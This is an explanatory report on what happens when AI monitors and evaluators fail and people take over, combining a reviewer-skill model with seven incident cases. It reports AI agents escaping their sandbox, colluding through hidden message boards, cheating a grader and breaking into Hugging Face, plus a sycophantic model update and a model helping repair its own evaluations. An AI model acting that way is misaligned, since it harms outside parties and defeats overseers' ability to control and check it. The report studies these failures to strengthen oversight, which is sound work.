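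The model treats checking as *signal detection*, in which a reviewer has to tell faulty work from good work using imperfect evidence. In the model, the reviewer gives each item a suspicion score. Scores for good items follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for faulty items follow the same curve shifted up by *d′*, so *d′* measures how far apart good and faulty work look to the reviewer.

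The reviewer rejects everything above a threshold. A threshold of 1.645 rejects 5% of the good items, which is the false-alarm rate in the main example. If *d′* is also 1.645, the threshold cuts the curve for faulty items in half and the reviewer catches 50% of errors. With a higher *d′*, more of that curve is above the threshold, so the reviewer catches more errors.

Independent evidence from different sources adds up in the square of *d′*:

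*d′*² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

Here 0.25 is the evidence available to people without special training, *K* is the reviewers' skill, and *G* is the checker's contribution, which falls to zero when the checker fails. The share of errors caught is Φ(*d′* − 1.645), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *x*.

Under these formulas, skill is less valuable when the checker is good. Suppose training could raise reviewers' skill from 0.48 to 1.48. They would go from catching about 53% of errors to 64% with a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a strong one (*G* = 16). The training costs the same either way, so an organization that weighs its cost against the errors avoided will buy less of it when the checker is strong.

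Reviewers' skill would still be very useful if the checker failed, but failures are rare in the example. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing each period, so it works for about 33 periods on average. A failed checker has an 88% chance of staying down for another period, so the average outage lasts about eight periods. Reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it.

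Gan and Gan calculated what organizations with three different checkers would do. The table shows these model outputs for an outage that begins after a long period of normal running:

| Checker's contribution (*G*) | Routine work kept for practice | Reviewers' skill (*K*) | Errors caught, checker working | At first failure | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
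| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The strongest checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But the organization using it keeps no routine work for its reviewers to practice on. When the checker first fails, they catch only 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without task-specific training would catch. At the organization with the weakest checker, reviewers catch 75.0% when it first fails.

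In the exposure-window formula, the strong checker gives a much lower normal rate of harm, *r*, than the weak checker, but a much higher rate during the window, *s*. With the strong checker, the share of errors missed rises about 110-fold, from 0.7% to 78.5%. With the weak checker, it less than doubles, from 13.2% to 25.0%. A large ratio can therefore partly reflect how good normal protection is. But the absolute rise is also much larger with the strong checker, at about 78 extra misses per 100 errors compared with 12.

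The organization with the strong checker still does better overall, missing 8.8% of errors over a long history of normal running and outages, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. If every error does about the same damage and errors arrive steadily, it makes sense to accept weaker reviewers in exchange for a stronger checker. That choice looks much worse if a single missed error during an outage could be catastrophic, or if somebody can choose when to introduce errors.

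An organization may also practice too little because other people suffer the consequences. With the middle checker, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm maintains a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its reviewers catch 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%. This matters for AI systems whose mistakes mostly hurt people outside the company that checks them.

Instead of minimizing average cost, an organization can set a minimum level of skill, such as requiring that reviewers always be able to catch half of all errors without the checker. In the example, the organizations with the two weaker checkers already meet this minimum, so their costs don't change, while costs rise by about 15% for the one with the strongest checker. Reviewers can also be more suspicious during an outage. If they reject 20% of good work instead of 5%, the least skilled team catches 50.6%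 of errors instead of 21.5% without extra training, but it also delays four times as much good work.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

The recovery in the table depends on the generous assumption that new training starts to help in the next period. If training takes longer to help, the organization needs a reserve of skill before the outage starts.

In a simple example from Gan and Gan, reviewers need a skill level of 1 to meet the standard, and they lose 10% of their skill each period. Training that begins when the automated checker fails doesn't help until four periods later, so reviewers have to make the first four decisions with the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they meet the standard only on the first decision.

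To be at 1 for the fourth decision, they need to start at 1/0.9³ = 1.372, or about 37% more than the standard seems to require. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the starting level must be the required level divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1.

Under the detection formula, this shortfall noticeably but not dramatically lowers the share of errors caught. A team that catches 50% of errors when the checker fails would catch about 41% by the fourth decision. To still catch 50% by then, it would have to start at about 60%.

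The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already close to finishing, qualified help can arrive sooner, or the outage is short. Manual checking during the outage may also keep people in practice, although the example doesn't include that effect. But retraining people after the checker fails doesn't improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

Catching 99% of errors without the checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate, takes a skill level of 15.5. That is more than six times what the organization with the middle checker has, before adding any reserve for decay. When even one miss is unacceptable, using a second automated checker or delaying the work may be more realistic.

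Fading skills are also hard to notice. For the middle organization, a test with 100 faulty and 100 good items estimates *d′*² with a standard error of about 0.8, but reviewers' *d′*² would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice or training. A manager who ran one such test each period could easily see scores improve while the reviewers were getting worse. Larger tests, or results pooled over many reviewers, would make the decline easier to detect.

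Testing people with and without the checker can help separate lost skill from automation bias. In the model, people's *d′*² with the checker should equal their unaided *d′*² plus the checker's. If they score lower, they may be ignoring good advice, deferring to bad advice, or relying on the same evidence as the checker. If their unaided score falls over time on comparable cases, lost skill is a more likely explanation.

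### When the result would reverse

All these figures depend on numbers that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Nobody has estimated them from a real organization, and a "period" in the model could be a week or a year. The model also assumes that people notice the failure at once, that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that reviewers supply evidence independent of the checker's. If a software update both disabled the checker and introduced new errors, the organization would have kept too little skill even by its own calculation.

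The central result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. If a better checker instead made expertise more useful, for example by finding suspicious patterns that only an expert can interpret, an organization might train its reviewers more, and they would be more skilled when the checker failed.

In the model, the reversal is possible only if reviewers are allowed to reject less than about 2.3% of good work and are catching fewer than half of the errors. The threshold is then so high that most faulty items score well below it, and a little extra evidence makes almost no difference. A better checker can move those scores closer to the threshold, where extra skill starts to make a difference. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the reversal happens when detection is between 3.9% and 28.5%. It cannot happen if the checker catches at least half of the errors with only the baseline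 evidence, as any checker worth relying on probably would.

The result does not hold in some other cases. If reviewers added nothing while the checker worked, their skill would matter only during outages, so a better checker would not make it less valuable. A law or company rule could also require the same training whichever checker is used. And some skills may last for years without practice, as the pilots' ability to control the aircraft largely did.

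Gan and Gan propose a direct test: an organization would give a checking tool to its teams in random order and regularly test how well they find errors without it. Unlike the colonoscopy study, this would compare teams with and without the tool over the same months. Until someone runs such a test, the model is best read as showing that good management doesn't automatically preserve people's ability to catch errors themselves, and that a checker's excellent record is little evidence of how well people would do without it.

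### People as the fallback for an AI evaluator

The model assumes that a checker adds useful evidence, but current AI evaluators add very little for some judgments about AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two research proposals. Experienced safety researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%.

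Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test has only 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The ranking of the models is therefore weak evidence of their relative ability. But strong results on other tasks evidently do not guarantee that a model can judge research proposals as experienced researchers do.

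A model can also score below chance because it consistently prefers the wrong thing. Baig and colleagues told both people and models not to focus on how well each proposal answered its research question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 60% overall and 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models scored 17 percentage points higher on those 18 pairs.

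The human figure of 77% is hard to interpret because the "right" answer for each pair was one researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs in which that researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated the 77% by drawing a score for each proposal at random from the other researchers who had rated it. A stricter comparison, limited to 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

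On less carefully chosen pairs of proposals, written for the same question, the researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time before any discussion, counting answers at every confidence level. After discussing the proposals with a partner, they agreed with researchers outside that discussion 49% of the time. Agreement rose clearly only for strongly confident answers, to 68%. If an AI evaluator failed and one researcher replaced it, another researcher might well choose differently on nearly half of such pairs.

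Some of the disagreements would be easy to fix. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of them to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about relevant earlier work. But they attribute 23% to different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. More practice at reviewing would not necessarily settle the last two kinds.

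Lack of time may explain part of the rest. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection weakens the test as a measure of how well experts can judge research, but six minutes per proposal may be realistic when an automated evaluator breaks down and a few busy people take over its queue.

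## What has happened when AI monitors and evaluators failed?

Public accounts of people taking over from a failed AI monitor or evaluator are hard to find. Developers publish test scores and sometimes explain a bad release, but they have little reason to write about a monitor that went down for an hour. Seven episodes between April 2025 and July 2026 are similar enough to be useful. Six are from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the seventh is from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars sent more requests for help than its remote staff could handle.

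### What reaches a person

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways people can back up an AI system. In handover, they take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. People who back up AI monitors mostly do error detection.

In 2026, OpenAI built a new monitor for a model that can work on a problem by itself for days. The company's older checks looked at actions one at a time, and according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The new monitor reviews the entire run so far. If it detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and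 may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

The user who wanted the work done therefore makes the decision. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of AI agents must pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe, and that agents produce plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. OpenAI made its long sessions easier to inspect, but a busy user has little reason to look until the monitor raises an alarm.

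OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out before running and did no damage. If OpenAI rated it low severity because it did no damage, the rating is a poor guide to how dangerous the next miss could be.

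OpenAI does not mention whether the session would pause, continue unmonitored or go to a person for review if this monitor stopped working. The omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's practice, since a public post about one model need not cover outages, and other documents may.

Evaluators' findings inform larger decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations and post-release monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, specialist teams test several versions of the model and write a report, another internal team criticises the report, and a senior safety officer and the chief executive decide which level of safeguards the model needs.

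Some of the tests had become too easy to be informative for Opus 4.6. The model had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out the next level of risk from automated AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on people's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with the tools available now or in the near future, though some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful tools.

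In effect, the survey was a human fallback for an evaluator that had failed. The failure was visible in the scores, which showed that the tests no longer separated safe models from risky ones. Nothing suggests that the 16 employees were wrong, but they all worked for the company that was about to release the model, and there was no longer a useful score to compare their answers with.

### Tests that approved a bad release

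In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand thought this one's behaviour was slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the measurements and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

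None of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The trial with users may also have been misleading. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and such trials also measured users' ratings and preferences. The same bias could therefore affect both the training and the trial, just as one disturbance can disable both channels of a safety system.

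The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI staff watching early use could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation), expecting this to remove much of the effect. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. Users were exposed for about five days, or a little over three if the new instructions worked well. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and risk-taking, but did not report any particular injury.

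OpenAI's tests also failed to predict how its long-running model would behave once staff started using it. In one internal exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the exercise's instructions were to publish them on a public website. The model followed the exercise's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the idea and used it in their own entries.

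OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like this one. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added the monitor and then restored access for a limited group. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the new safeguards. Neither the number of users nor the length of the pause is public, so this is only modest evidence that the new safeguards work. It is still a documented case of people stopping a system, changing it and restarting it without noticing any serious problem.

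### Faults that the tests did not reveal

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but the cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the models. One fault affected a small percentage of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September, and its effects grew in the last week, according to Anthropic's status page as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went wrong, InfoQ reports.

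Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. Willison notes that Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. According to its status page entry for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes and put remedies in place by 12 September.

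A fault that affects few requests is very hard to detect from a test score. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 500 questions, of which it normally gets 80% right, and a fault spoils 1% of the answers. That is about five answers, so the score will fall by at most one percentage point, while chance alone would typically move it by almost two. A service with this fault and millions of users would give bad answers to a great many of them.

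Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the tool's quality to three changes, each of which Anthropic had tested.

The first began on 4 March, when Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default. Tests had shown that less reasoning made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly shortened delays. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic already knew about the loss when it made the change, but misjudged how much it would matter.

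The second was a bug in a change Anthropic released on 26 March. The change should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model continued with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

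The third change was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on 16 April after weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. The reviewer found the bug when it used a newer model, Opus 4.7, and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This test resembles one with a seeded error, since engineers already knew about the bug, but a single bug is too small a sample to measure how many others either model would miss.

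In both episodes, the service silently got worse, and the tests that were supposed to check it had never been able to detect these faults. Because the tests had not lost any function, neither episode was strictly a silent failure of an evaluator. A monitor that runs on a language model could deteriorate silently as the service did, though neither episode is evidence that one has.

User complaints, including specific examples, were crucial in finding the Claude Code faults. A weakened monitor would probably attract fewer complaints. Users notice when a tool forgets what it was doing, but a monitor that has stopped flagging dangerous actions interrupts them less often, which they may mistake for an improvement.

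### More questions than people can answer

Waymo's robotaxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some answers came so late that waiting cars added to the congestion.

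In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, so staff may have needed to free one car before they could move the next, rather than treat each as a separate problem. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

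A small shortage of staff can quickly cause long delays. Suppose remote workers can answer 100 requests an hour and 150 arrive. After two hours, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait an hour for an answer. If only 90 requests arrived each hour, the same staff would keep up. This may be why the arrangement had worked during smaller outages, as Waymo says it did.

Waymo is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars should then send fewer confirmation requests, which should shorten the queue. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and whether it is safe to reduce them depends on how often the answers corrected a car that was about to make a mistake. Waymo doesn't report that figure, the number of requests it received, or how long the cars waited.

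In San Francisco, the traffic lights failed, not an AI monitor or evaluator, and this greatly increased the demand for a human check that had been adequate on ordinary days. A failed monitor could have the same effect by sending people all the decisions it had been making. The harm would also depend on whether waiting is safe. A programming tool that waits for approval usually just delays the user, but a car that waits in an intersection can block an ambulance.

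### Repairs and restarts

The most serious of the seven cases began with an alert that people received and investigated. In summer 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments and intended them to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI released with it give this sequence:

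- On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Responders found that agents in the test were leaving each other messages on a server that supplied them with software. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents made the server unavailable. After another alert the next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it.
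- On 5 and 6 July, staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- On 8 July, agents got round the repaired controls, reached the internet and set up a new message board.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they were looking for solutions to the test.
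- On 19 July, a further alert led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected the activity with Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the responders in June had seen it too. But the leaders of the July response did not realise the board existed or how significant it was. As in Zurich on the night of the Überlingen collision, the people in charge lacked facts that others in the same organization had.

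The July repair closed the known holes in the server but did not change the agents' behaviour. Agents stuck on a problem had learned to look for help outside their assigned environment, and some had trained while the first message board was available. When the test restarted, they looked for another way out. In this respect, the repair was similar to the temporary fixes at the Swedish factories.

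The repair did not necessarily make matters worse. The agents had already controlled the server for more than a week, and leaving it in that state might have led to a larger break-in. The restart allowed the harm, because the agents in these tests could not have attacked Hugging Face while the tests were off. The harm began within four days of the restart, and OpenAI detected it eight days after that.

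OpenAI had also chosen to run ExploitGym in what amounts to a degraded mode. To find out what the models could do, it left out several protections that it uses in its products, including an automated reviewer of the agents' actions. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has not said how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged in the same records, which makes the result somewhat less impressive, because a tool that raises too many alarms can create a backlog like the one in Waymo's queue.

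The evaluator had flaws too. The published version of ExploitGym gives a model credit only if it finds the answer by exploiting the intended weakness, but OpenAI's version checked only the answer. Most of the agents involved had already obtained the answer by cheating, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the stricter rule applied. OpenAI's grader would presumably have counted their answers as successes, even though they didn't demonstrate the ability the test was supposed to measure.

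Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Including impossible tasks without a way to give up can make an evaluator's score misleading. In this case, it also helped to cause the behaviour that the operators then had to deal with.

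OpenAI later paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring to more of them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed during development, so developers have a reason to leave some work unmonitored.

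Engineers can also introduce errors while they repair an evaluator. The Opus 4.6 system card says that Anthropic staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warns that a model with bad goals could influence the system that measures it, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

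Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thought dangerous goals were unlikely in models trained by its current methods, and it had found no evidence of them in this one. The second reason is weaker than the first, because that finding presumably relied partly on evaluations the model had helped to repair. Anthropic reported no error or harm, so this is a hazard rather than an accident. However, the model could cause an accident without bad intentions. If it mistakenly made a test slightly easier while repairing it, the test could produce a wrong verdict and still appear to be working.

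### Which kinds of failure the cases show

The cases fit unevenly into four kinds of failure: outages, silent failures, wrong verdicts and overloaded human backups. In an *outage*, the check stops and the failure is announced. A *wrong verdict* is a mistaken judgment by a check that is running as designed, or by the people who interpret it. An *overloaded human backup* is a person or team that receives more decisions than they can handle in time.

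| Case | Kind of failure | How the problem came to light | Time until people fixed or contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 tests | Nearest to an outage | Scores reached the limit of the tests | Not fixed before release |
| Claude faults, 2025 | Silent failure of the service | Users complained | Up to 30 days for one fault |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Silent failure of the service, wrong verdicts | Users complained | 34, 15 and 4 days |
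| GPT-4o update | Wrong verdict | Staff watched early use | About 5 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Wrong verdict | Staff monitored internal use | Not stated |
| Hugging Face break-in | Wrong verdict by people on a real alert | Security tools raised alerts | 23 days after the first alert |
| Waymo | Overloaded human backup | Cars stopped in the street | Not stated |

None of the seven cases involved a monitor going offline and people taking over its checks. Most of the problems became public because users or another company noticed them, so such outages may still be common, and the table can't show which kind of failure is most common.

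Only in the Waymo case did the human response clearly cause harm, because late answers kept cars standing in traffic. In the OpenAI case, the agents broke into Hugging Face after a human decision to continue, a repair and a restart, but they might have done so even if nobody had intervened. Most of the harm from the GPT-4o update and the Claude Code changes came before people intervened, and it stopped once they reversed the changes.

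## Does human fallback for an AI monitor create a similar period of raised risk?

A failed AI monitor almost certainly raises the risk of harm until it works again, because harmful actions that it would have blocked now go through. How far the risk rises is less clear, because public accounts of such outages are too rare to measure it. An estimate therefore has to combine invented numbers with measurements of how well monitors and people catch dangerous actions.

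The exposure window has up to three phases. During the *unnoticed failure*, the monitor has stopped working and nobody knows. During *human fallback*, people know about the failure and check some of the work themselves. During the *restart*, the monitor is running again, but a backlog of unchecked work remains. If the failure is announced, the first phase doesn't occur.

### One bad day in a hundred

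Suppose an AI system takes 100,000 actions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones, so an average of 0.5 get through on a normal day.

One day the monitor fails silently at midnight, and nobody notices for six hours. On average, 2.5 harmful actions happen in that time, and all of them get through. For the other 18 hours, people check a random 2% of the actions and catch 75% of the harmful ones they see. On average, they see 0.15 of the 7.5 harmful actions in that period and stop 0.11, so about 7.4 get through. In total, about 9.9 harmful actions get through that day, about 20 times the normal number.

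If one day in 100 has an outage like this, the other 99 days have 49.5 misses in total, and the outage day accounts for about 17% of all misses. But a slightly better monitor would help about as much as preventing the outage. Preventing it avoids 9.4 misses, while raising the monitor's normal catch rate from 95% to 96% avoids about 10 over the same 100 days.

Human fallback stops almost no harmful actions in this example. People make 1,500 checks and stop 0.11 harmful actions, or one for every 13,000 checks. Even perfect reviewers would stop only 0.15, because they don't know which actions to check. Gan and Gan discuss some AI control schemes in which a trusted model picks the outputs that a small team audits, so a team without the model would also have no way to choose what to audit. If a crude rule could pick out 2% of actions that included half of the harmful ones, the same number of checks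 would stop 2.8 harmful actions.

The size of the rise depends mainly on how good the monitor was. If a monitor catches a share *c* of the harmful actions, losing it completely multiplies the misses by 1/(1 − *c*). That factor is 20 for a monitor that catches 95%, and about 6 for Claude Code's monitor, based on the test in which it missed 17% of real dangerous actions. In a robot system described in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), one safety check detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person was too close, so losing it would raise the misses by about a third.

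The invented catch rate for people looks too high. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful if they had been working on their own code or had been told that a monitor was down. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the monitor the default.

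Anthropic's testers saw every request, however, and catching 13.6% of everything is about nine times as good as catching 75% of a random 2%. The table shows how the example changes with this and other assumptions:

| Version of the example | Missed on a normal day | Missed on the outage day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 | 9.9 | 20 |
| Someone notices after 1 hour instead of 6 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 20 |
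| People check every action and catch 75% | 0.5 | 4.4 | 9 |
| Monitor catches 89%, people check every action and catch 13.6% | 1.1 | 9.0 | 8 |
| The system stops when someone notices, after 6 hours | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| The system stops when someone notices, after 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Noticing the failure five hours sooner makes a large difference if the system then stops, but no visible difference if people check a random 2% instead.

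Anthropic's data on real sessions suggest a smaller ratio than any in the table except the last. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor, a ratio of 2.6. But users chose which mode to work in, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so it can't give the risk per session or per action.

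### How long a failure stays unnoticed

The unnoticed phase may last far longer than six hours. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence, because their record systems contain hundreds of automatic alerts that protect patients rather than the doctors who read them. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) describes an alert at a Boston hospital that reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. The alert stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another system.

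*CDSS Change Impacts Patient Safety* (2016), a summary of the case by the consultancy ThinkReliability, reports that the alert did not fire from November 2009 to February 2013. Someone noticed the failure during a demonstration of the feature, and staff fixed it the next day. By then, an estimated 9,774 alerts had failed to fire. The number of missed tests is presumably lower, since doctors can order the test without a reminder.

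Wright and colleagues also surveyed the doctors and managers in charge of hospitals' information systems. Of the 29 who replied, 93% had seen at least one alert malfunction, and two-thirds saw malfunctions at least once a year. The sample is small, and people who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, searched more systematically at a hospital in Oregon. They plotted how often each of 226 alerts had appeared over five years and investigated 21 odd patterns. Four were malfunctions that neither the staff who maintained the alerts nor the doctors who used them had noticed. In three of the four, the alert had wrongly stopped appearing, or nearly so. Another nine patterns remained unexplained. Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months is a rate of one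 per alert every 173 years, so a hospital with 200 alerts could expect about one a year.

The same kind of chart could reveal that an AI monitor has stopped working, but only if the monitor normally raises enough alarms. In the example, a monitor with no false alarms would block about 2.4 actions in six hours. Even if it worked perfectly, there would be a 9% chance of it blocking nothing in that time, so six hours without a block would be weak evidence of a failure. False alarms annoy users, but they make a failure easier to notice. Claude Code's monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on Anthropic staff's work. At that rate, the example system would have about 17 false alarms an hour, and their absence would be obvious by the end of the first hour.

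They would not reveal a partial failure, where the monitor misses one kind of harm but otherwise works normally. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several possible causes, including gaps in coverage, out-of-date information and wrongly set thresholds. Suppose the monitor's catch rate halved, to 47.5%, and nobody noticed for 30 days. About 140 extra harmful actions would get through, 15 times as many as on the day with a complete outage. A partial failure is therefore likely to do more harm than a complete outage, and no human fallback begins until someone finds it.

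### Restarting with a backlog

When the monitor comes back at the end of the bad day, 98,500 actions have run without any check, and nearly all of the 9.9 missed harmful actions are among them. The repaired monitor could check the records and find about nine of these. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would also flag nearly 400 harmless actions, so someone would have to examine about 43 alarms for each real one. If the monitor can process 120,000 actions a day and 100,000 new ones arrive daily, it will need about five days to clear the backlog.

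Meanwhile, the harmful actions can do more damage and may become impractical to reverse. Other people may copy a leaked password or build on a corrupted file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls it *contamination* when an agent keeps a faulty result and uses it in later steps.

The people who supervise the restart may also be busy fixing errors missed during the fallback phase. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of office work that passes through AI, counts both the time people spend reviewing and the time they later spend fixing errors that got past review. Applied to an outage, the model implies that fixing these errors leaves people with less attention for the backlog. If customers or another department fix the errors instead, the team's own figures will understate the work the outage caused.

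Models of such backlogs may still be too optimistic. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes that human reviewers are always right, however long the queue, and leaves the effect of fatigue to future research. If tired reviewers dismiss the last few hundred alarms without checking them carefully, they will clear the backlog but miss some of the harmful actions.

Holding work during the outage is much safer than letting it run unchecked, because any harm it could cause has not yet happened. But the restart releases the held actions, and some may no longer be appropriate.

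### How far the machine analogy holds

A jammed machine usually hurts nobody until someone reaches in to clear it, whereas a failed AI monitor endangers people, most of whom are not on site, whether or not anyone responds. Human fallback is therefore safer, if only slightly, than letting the AI continue unchecked. But it is riskier than stopping the AI, because reviewers will approve some harmful actions that would otherwise not have happened. Reviewers also have less reason than a fitter to be careful, since their mistakes won't injure them.

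The volume of work makes the AI case worse. Someone clearing a jam deals with one problem at one machine, usually after it has stopped. In the example, checking 2% of the actions at a minute each takes 33 hours of work a day, and checking all of them would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overwhelmed long before any failure reveals the problem.

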